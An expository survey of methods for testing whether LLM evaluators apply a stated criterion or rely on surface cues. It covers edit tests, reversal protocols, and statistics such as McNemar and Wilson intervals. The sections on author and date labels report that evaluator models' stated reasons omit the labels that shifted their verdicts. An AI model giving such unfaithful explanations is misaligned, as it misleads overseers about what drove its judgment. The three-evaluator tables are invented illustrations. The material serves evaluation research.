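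*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor, tested seven evaluators on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, the evidence might support the claim "The method may improve forecasts in this river basin." Replacing "this river basin" with "all river basins" widens the claim's scope, and removing "may" makes it stronger. Either edit should change the verdict, but a formatting change should not.

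Three people reviewed all 478 edits without knowing which sentence in each pair was the original. Chen and colleagues kept 246 edits that most reviewers agreed had changed the claim in the intended direction and 96 that most agreed had left it unchanged. The LLM evaluators graded each sentence, and the researchers used a cutoff to convert each grade into a verdict. They set the cutoff separately for each evaluator so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the style edits.

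| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more or less formal | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

Overall, 31.9% of verdicts changed when the answer's claim changed, and 5.5% changed when only its style did. The evaluators responded to substance almost six times as often as to style, but missed about two thirds of the changes in substance. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most, 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout caught 9.3%.

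Some of the misses may come from the cutoff. An evaluator can notice that a claim is stronger and lower its grade by too little to change the verdict. Several of the evaluators used only a few different grades, which makes this more likely. (The abstract also says that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the paper's results section lists that experiment as not yet run.)

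Hu and colleagues measured in 2024 whether evaluators' verdicts change when they should, although Chen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had done so. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) offers software that pairs edits that should change a verdict with changes to formatting, wording and length.

Evaluators can also flag differences that don't matter. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) tested eight evaluators on radiology reports and found that they tended to report too many discrepancies and had trouble separating clinically important errors from harmless variation. An evaluator that flags every edit will catch every real error, so a test needs style edits as well as changes of substance to show whether the evaluator can tell them apart.

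Style is not always to blame when an evaluator fails. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The original scores had all been wrong by at least two points, and 88.9% were still wrong by that much after the rewrite. Because the researchers had selected solutions with large scoring errors, a few scores would probably have improved on a second grading anyway, so even this small improvement may overstate the role of style.

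### Labels about the author or date

The safest way to hold an answer's substance constant is to leave the answer unchanged and vary only what the prompt says about it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this with 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. Two evaluators chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason.

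One version of the prompt labeled the first text as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950. The other version swapped the dates. The texts kept their positions, so a fixed preference for the first position would affect both versions equally. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted by 16 points. Labeling one answer as written by an expert and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points.

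The paper describes this "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that changed, but the calculation gives a net figure, in which changes toward and away from the newer label cancel out. For GPT-4o, at least 30 of the 100 choices must have changed, and as many as 86 could have. If 20 of 100 choices changed at random, a net shift of up to about 9 points would be unsurprising, so the shifts of 3 to 7 points for several author labels are weak evidence on their own.

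None of the explanations mentioned a label. They gave reasons such as clarity or completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six evaluators and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for stories with date and education labels. A positive shift means the evaluator favored the text labeled as newer or as written by an educated author.

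| Evaluator | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Despite the paper's title, some evaluators mentioned the labels. On the ELI5 questions, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, and the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. The same two models mentioned ethnicity labels in 25% and 46% of explanations, although those labels shifted their choices by 0 and −3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any evaluator, and no explanation mentioned them.

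These labels may sometimes be relevant. An expert is more likely to be right, and a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, so an evaluator that can't check an answer has some reason to use the label. That reason is weaker for stories. Even when the label is relevant, an evaluator's explanation is misleading if it leaves the label out, because a reader who sees only a remark about clarity can't tell that the date affected the judgment.

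### What explanations can show

At least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 story choices changed when the dates did, but it never mentioned the dates in its explanations. Even a completely candid evaluator could leave out a date that made no difference, though the dates did affect these choices. An explanation that omits a surface cue is therefore poor evidence that the cue had no effect.

Mentions of a label are also hard to interpret, because counting them doesn't distinguish explanations that rely on the label from those that dismiss it as irrelevant.

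The output format may have contributed to the problem. Both studies required the evaluator to give its choice before its reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. Asking the evaluator to reason first might have produced different results. All the models tested are also well behind current ones.

For the same reason, an explanation that uses the criterion's vocabulary is weak evidence that the evaluator applied the criterion. A researcher can test the explanation by changing the feature it mentions. Suppose an evaluator chooses the polished bridge summary and gives accuracy as the reason. If accuracy did determine the choice, correcting the clumsy summary's details or adding errors to the polished one should affect it.

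### True and false answers with exchanged surface features

Style and substance are often linked in reference datasets. TruthfulQA pairs each question about a common misconception with a true and a false answer, and the true answer often contains a word like "no" or "not" because it denies a myth. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple program without access to the questions picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, using six features that included negation, hedging and length.

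Preference benchmarks have similar patterns. Chen and colleagues found that programs using only surface features predicted 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, but only 54.7% of the preferences in RM-Bench, where right and wrong answers appear in the same three styles.

Namjoo and colleagues then wrote 131 new pairs that swapped the usual features of true and false answers. The true answers were short, positive statements, and the false ones were longer, began with a negation and contained a hedge. For a question about juice cleanses, the true answer was "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets." The false one began "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice" and followed this with the claim that the liver often can't cope alone.

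They tested nine classifiers, each trained on TruthfulQA to predict truth from a language model's internal representation of an answer. They also trained versions on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, which excluded the pairs that most strongly linked truth to surface features. The table shows five of the nine, along with a classifier that used only the six features. The ordinary items are another 131 new pairs, with no instructions about style. Random guessing would score 50%.

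| Classifier based on | Ordinary items, full training set | Exchanged items, full training set | Exchanged items, cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.4% | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 64.9% | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.4% | 58.8% | 63.4% |
| ModernBERT | 53.4% | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| Six surface features only | 59.5% | 0% | 0% |

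The Llama classifier's 26.7% is far below chance, so it was systematically choosing answers that looked true. Cleaning the training data significantly improved five of the nine classifiers' accuracy on the exchanged items and didn't significantly change any classifier's accuracy on the ordinary items. Training on random sets of 476 pairs brought no such improvement, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause.

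These were trained classifiers rather than prompted evaluators, and surface features predicted the label in their training data. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use style as a sign of truth, but not how often an evaluator given a written criterion does so. The same items could test that.

### Using a language model to certify the items

Namjoo and colleagues' method for selecting the exchanged items is partly circular. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the items, and GPT-5.4 had to confirm with high confidence that the true answer was true and the false one was false. If the exchanged features misled GPT-5.4 in some pairs, it would have rejected the pairs that best expose this weakness. It rejected 18 of the 179 candidates that reached it, and either bad items or bad judgments could explain those rejections.

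The authors then checked every remaining pair against written sources. This makes the labels more trustworthy but doesn't restore any good pairs that GPT-5.4 had rejected. The set is also a poor test of GPT-5.4, because that model has already judged every item in it correctly.

The same model flagged 40 of the 111 pairs written with the final instructions because the rewritten false answer no longer made quite the same claim as the plain version. Namjoo and colleagues kept these pairs because both answers could still have the right labels, which is enough for a truth test. In a two-by-two design, the mismatch would be a flaw because the substance would have changed along with the style.

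Awkward wording is another possible cue. The instructions suggested adding negation to false statements by writing, for example, that ostriches never resist burying their heads. An evaluator could pass the test by rejecting such an answer for its odd wording rather than its false claim.

### When an edit changes more than intended

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes what the criterion covers. Removing the single word "may" matters a great deal if the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence. A complete rewrite in informal English may change the verdict on tone without affecting the verdict on evidence. People don't always apply a criterion as written. Hu and colleagues defined fluency so that repetition was a fault, but their annotators, like GPT-3.5, largely overlooked it.

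Adding length without adding content is especially difficult. Chen and colleagues had a language model pad sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence may not support. Most reviewers thought the claim had changed in 31 of the first 46 padded or elaborated sentences. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 5 of 46, but the reviewers still disagreed about descriptions added to names. One thought these changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of lengthening edit, so their finding that verdicts rarely change with style doesn't cover length.

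A model that tries to change only an answer's style can also change its substance. In early attempts at the exchanged items, adding a negation sometimes made the false answer true. For example, an answer saying that ostriches do *not* bury their heads has the right surface features for the test, but it is true when it should be false.

A rewriting model also adds its own style, such as words or sentence patterns it uses often. If people wrote the clumsy summaries and a model polished them, a preference for the polished versions could be a preference for that model's writing. *RM-Bench* has a mild form of this problem, because its Markdown answers are the originals and a language model produced the two plainer versions.

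*RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how features of an answer affect a reward model's scores, uses rewrites of rewrites to check for such side effects. In the bridge example, a model would make the accurate polished summary clumsy and then polish it again. The difference

trace effect = score of original − score after rewriting twice

should be zero if rewriting changed nothing but the intended feature. If it isn't, comparing the clumsy version with the twice-rewritten one is fairer than comparing it with the original, since both have then been through the model. Even a zero difference can't rule out traces that the evaluator happens to ignore, or a gain in one respect that cancels a loss in another, so someone still has to check that the day, the month and the number of weeks survived.

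## Running the tests together and reading the results

None of these tests is enough by itself. An evaluator that reports a general impression can pass two of them by following a reversed scale and ignoring the order of the score levels. An evaluator that reads the criterion can still fail a criterion reversal because it favors a certain number. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running all the tests on the same items.

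### A protocol for one evaluator and one criterion

Suppose the evaluator judges one answer at a time on factual consistency. In the original prompt, the criterion is "No detail in the answer conflicts with the article", and the two levels are 1 (not met) and 2 (met). The same steps work with five levels, but the arithmetic is shorter with two.

1. Have people label each answer on the criterion, and have others who haven't seen the criterion label its overall quality. The discordant items are those on which the two labels differ. If there are too few, write more, for example by putting wrong details into polished answers. Include about as many answers that meet the criterion as fail it.
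2. Fix the prompt, the model version, the temperature and the rule for extracting a verdict from a reply. Write down the expected result of each test.
3. Run the original prompt twice to measure repeat agreement.
4. Replace the criterion with nonsense of the same length and layout. Run this once with the two levels only and once with the added option "the criterion is unreadable".
5. Replace the criterion with its exact negation, "At least one detail in the answer conflicts with the article", and keep 2 = met. Have two people confirm that every answer meets exactly one of the two versions.
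6. Restore the criterion and reverse the scale, so that 1 = met and 2 = not met. Check that nothing else in the prompt mentions the old numbers.
7. Restore the scale and list level 2 before level 1.
8. Put one wrong detail into each of 50 accurate answers. Separately, change only the style of 50 answers. Have people check both sets of edits.

With 100 answers, steps 3 to 7 take 700 replies and step 8 takes another 100. If the evaluator compares two answers instead, the researcher asks for a single letter, swaps the answers in step 7 and adds a null test with identical answers.

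### Three evaluators with the same agreement

The table continues the example with 100 answers, of which 50 meet the criterion and 20 are discordant. All the results are invented. The third evaluator applies the criterion but is biased toward the number 2. It correctly gives a 2 to all 50 accurate answers, but also gives a 2 to 20 of the 50 inaccurate ones.

| Result | Ideal | Reads the criterion | Reports a general impression | Reads it but favors "2" |
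|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: matches with the reference | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Original prompt: matches on the 20 discordant items | 20 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Repeated prompt: same verdict | 100 | 95 | 97 | 95 |
| Nonsense criterion, two levels only: matches on the 20 discordant items | – | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Criterion reversal: verdict changes | 100 | 92 | 4 | 60 |
| Criterion reversal: "met" both times | 0 | 4 | 48 | 40 |
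| Criterion reversal: "not met" both times | 0 | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| Scale reversal: same verdict after conversion | 100 | 92 | 95 | 60 |
| Level order reversed: same verdict | 100 | 93 | 96 | 94 |
| Wrong detail added: "met" becomes "not met" (of 50) | 50 | 32 | 1 | 30 |
| Style changed: verdict changes (of 50) | 0 | 3 | 47 | 2 |

A wrong detail almost never changes the second evaluator's verdict, but a change of style nearly always does. Only four of its verdicts change after the criterion reversal, about as many as change when the researcher repeats the prompt. Its good results on the scale and order reversals show only that it reports its impression consistently.

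The first and third evaluators are harder to tell apart because they match the reference equally often on the discordant items. The third changes its verdict on only 60 answers after the criterion reversal. In all 40 failures it answered "met" both times, and "met" was number 2 in both prompts. Judged by their count alone, these failures could look like partial neglect of the criterion. The impression-only evaluator's failures split evenly between "met" and "not met", because it repeats its earlier verdicts.

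The scale reversal supports this diagnosis. The deficit (repeat agreement minus agreement after reversal) is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 for the third evaluator and 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 for the first. A preference for the last level in the list would have the same effect, since level 2 comes last in both prompts. The order reversal rules that out, because 94 verdicts stayed the same when level 2 moved to the top.

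The researcher can also use the scale reversal to find the third evaluator's errors. In all 20 errors, the evaluator gave a 2 to an inaccurate answer, and these verdicts change once 2 means "not met". The 60 verdicts that do not change are all correct.

The nonsense criterion is less informative. The two evaluators that read the criterion lose most of their matches on discordant items because they fall back on a general impression. The impression-only evaluator already had no matches on those items.

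The first evaluator also did better on added errors than its score of 32 out of 50 suggests. It had wrongly failed 10 of the accurate answers before the errors were added, so only 40 of the errors could have changed a "met" to "not met", and it caught 32 of those.

### Testing whether a difference is more than noise

A deficit of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Because every prompt uses the same 100 answers, the researcher can compare the results answer by answer, which is more sensitive than comparing two percentages. The next table shows this comparison for the evaluator that favors "2".

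| | Same verdict after scale reversal | Different verdict after scale reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when repeated | 58 | 37 | 95 |
| Different verdict when repeated | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the answers on which the two comparisons gave different results. (Statisticians call these discordant pairs, which are unrelated to discordant items.) Here, b = 37 verdicts survived the repeat but not the reversal, and c = 2 survived the reversal but not the repeat. If reversing the scale were no more disruptive than repeating the prompt, b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is

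z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (37 − 2) / √39 = 5.6

Values beyond 1.96 in either direction occur by chance about 5% of the time, so this difference is almost certainly real. For the evaluator that reads the criterion, suppose b = 6 and c = 3. Then z = 3 / √9 = 1, which is not good evidence of a scale effect.

With such small counts, researchers often use an exact version of the test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test because it misses too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. For 6 and 3, the exact value is 0.51 and the mid-p value is 0.34. In a medical example with a split of 7 to 1, the exact test gave 0.070 and the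 mid-p test gave 0.039, so only the mid-p result was significant at the 5% level. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5%.

Asgari and colleagues used the exact test in their study of checklists. In one run, an evaluator with ten checks failed 29 faithful responses that it had passed without a checklist, and passed none that it had failed without one. Twenty-nine tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way about four times in a billion.

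McNemar's test can miss large changes that cancel out. When the first evaluator falls back on a general impression under the nonsense criterion, it loses 16 matches on discordant items but gains 16 on the others, so b = c = 16 and z = 0. Testing the discordant items separately gives a split of 16 to 0, with an exact p-value of 0.00003.

### Confidence intervals and the number of discordant items

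A confidence interval shows how large the effect might be. The bootstrap, a common method, draws 100 answers at random from the 100 in the test, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the deficit, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the deficits above, the interval is about 0.25 to 0.45 for the evaluator that favors "2" and about −0.03 to 0.09 for the one that reads the criterion.

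Each draw must keep all of an item's data together, including its verdicts under every prompt. If several answers come from one article, the researcher should draw whole articles, because an evaluator that misreads an article may misjudge every summary of it. Kim and colleagues did this in their scale-reversal study. Their extra check on gpt-4o-mini had 1,413 scores from only 30 articles. Agreement after reversal was 65.0%, with an interval from 61.4% to 68.7%. Treating the scores as independent would give an interval from about 62.6% to 67.5%, so drawing whole articles makes the interval almost 50% wider.

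Even these intervals can be too narrow when the sample is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. For a simple proportion they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

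[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z = 1.96. The table applies the formula to an evaluator that matches the reference on 80% of the discordant items.

| Discordant items | Matches | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Twenty discordant items are enough to distinguish an evaluator with 16 matches from one with none, but not enough for finer distinctions. The interval for zero matches runs from 0% to 16%. (The normal-approximation formula would give it zero width, as if the result were certain.) With 14 matches the interval is 48% to 85%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, and the intervals for 12 and 16 matches overlap widely.

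The number of items needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. Averaged over 15 scenarios, Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p test needed 24 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 35 percentage points, 43 pairs for 25 points and about 104 for 15 points. They warn against planning a study from these averages because the number varies greatly between scenarios. Still, a researcher probably needs at least 100 discordant items to detect moderate effects on them.

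### How much verdicts vary between runs

In the invented example, repeat agreement is at least 95%. Some real evaluators are less stable, and the instability is unevenly distributed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but for each model 8 of the 29 questions had rates above 20%, and the highest rate was 56%. (A rate above 50% is possible because the models could also declare a tie.)

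Two runs disagree more often than these rates suggest, since either run could give the minority verdict. If 20% of verdicts on a question differ from the majority and only two verdicts are possible, two runs disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Yagubyan describes the average as one verdict in seven changing on a rerun, so that figure is too low.

But the 13.6% may include a position effect as well as run-to-run noise, because Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers from run to run. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, and both evaluators were small OpenAI models that are now well behind the best. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

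Taking a majority vote over several runs also helps make the verdict more repeatable. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and eleven runs 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. Voting doesn't make the verdict more accurate, because if the individual verdicts are based on general impressions, the majority is too.

These results mean that, in the combined protocol, one repeat is enough to estimate the average noise but not to identify the unstable items. If an item always received the same verdict until the scale was reversed, the reversal is probably the cause of the change, but a change means little on an item whose verdict varies anyway. A researcher who wants to interpret individual items should run every prompt several times and compare the majority verdicts.

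### Which single verdicts to trust

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a particular verdict is wrong without using human labels. Their method, SCUR, takes several evaluators that each choose between two answers, and calculates three signals:

- how close the group's combined preference is to an even split;
- how uncertain each evaluator is, and how far its preference departs from what the other evaluators' preferences predict;
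- how much the preference shifts when the prompt changes, for example when the answers swap places or the rubric becomes stricter.

The method converts each signal to a percentile between 0 and 1, written u, c and s, and combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

In one case, three of the five evaluators chose the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, so the risk was 1 − (0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246)^(1/3) = 0.79. In another case, every evaluator chose the same wrong answer, but the preference was among the most sensitive to prompt changes, and the risk was 0.97.

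Averaged over five datasets, the group's majority verdict was wrong on about 27% of items. Among the half that SCUR rated safest, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler method. SCUR also did better on items where at least 80% of the evaluators agreed. But only three of the datasets included changed prompts, and two of those had fewer than 100 test items. Ba and colleagues also warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when evaluators share a bias. If they all favor polished prose regardless of the order or the rubric's strictness, all three signals will be low.

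Another approach borrows item response theory from educational testing, where researchers use it to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to separate the quality of an answer from the effect of the prompt. They gave seven models each prompt in four versions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their model for the probability of a score of at least k is

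P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the answer's estimated quality, α is how sharply the scores separate good answers from bad ones, and β is the quality at which a score of k or higher becomes more likely than not. Each prompt version has its own α and set of thresholds β, but θ stays the same. If α = 2, θ = 0.5 and β = 0, the probability is 73%. If typos raise β to 0.5, it falls to 50%, although the answer hasn't changed.

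Choi and colleagues then run two checks. The first is whether answers with the same score are about equally similar in estimated quality under all four versions, allowing a variation of up to 10%. The second is whether at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No model passed both checks on every criterion. On the consistency of SummEval summaries, GPT-4o passed the first check with a variation of 5% and GPT-4o-mini failed it with 92%, but both easily passed the second.

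They recommend comparing an evaluator with people only after it has passed both checks. This order is sensible, but passing is not evidence that the evaluator uses the criterion. The estimate of θ comes from the evaluator's own scores, so if those scores reflect a steady general impression, θ will measure that impression.

The study also shows a disadvantage of two-level scales. The lowest results on the second check were for understandability in conversations, which was rated on only two levels. Between 34% and 53% of the variation reflected real differences, depending on the model. A two-level scale makes reversals easy to interpret, but each verdict gives little information, so the researcher needs more items.

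### Faults that imitate surface reliance or hide it

A flawed test can make a good evaluator look as if it ignores the criterion, or make a bad one look sound.

| Fault | Effect | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of answering "no" | Imitates neglect of a reversed criterion | Nearly all unchanged verdicts are "not met" | Count the two kinds of unchanged verdict separately, or ask for a choice between two answers |
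| Unparsed replies | Can imitate or hide neglect | More verdicts are missing under some prompts than others | Rerun them, and report the number missing for each prompt |
| Ceiling effect | Hides a response to style or substance | Most answers get the top level | Add weaker answers or finer levels |
| Too few hard items | Hides reliance on a general impression | Agreement is high, but few items are discordant | Add discordant items and report them separately |
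| Unchecked reversals | Imitates neglect of a reversed criterion | Failures cluster on answers that meet neither version | Have people label the answers under both versions |

The reversal results in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* clearly show the first symptom. Asking the evaluator to choose between two answers removes this symptom, but the researcher then has to check for position effects.

Unreadable replies can distort the results whether the researcher counts them or drops them. If the software records one as "not met", the verdict can appear unchanged even though the evaluator never gave it. Kim and colleagues dropped an item from their comparison of averaging methods if its score was missing in any run, and they acknowledge that this can bias the sample. That would happen if, for example, long answers led to both unreadable replies and unstable scores. A simple safeguard is to calculate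 the result with and without the unreadable replies. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are unreadable after a criterion reversal and 80 of the other 90 verdicts change. The change rate is 89% without the unreadable replies, but with them it could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

Yagubyan's study may have a ceiling effect. When the two evaluators scored the answers separately, the average gap between the two answers to a question was at most 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that the evaluators were choosing winners with little evidence of a difference in quality. But the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room for a gap.

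A useless evaluator can also look accurate if the test set has an uneven mix of good and bad answers. Asgari and colleagues had a rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% = 89%. On a balanced set it would be 52%, about the same as guessing. Reporting the rates for correct and flawed reports separately avoids the problem.

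Easy items also make an evaluator look more stable than it will be in use. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared evaluators on answers from six models of very different ability and on six answers from a single model. Inconsistency was about 200% higher on the single model's answers, which were closer in quality. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People were also inconsistent on up to 33% of pairs.
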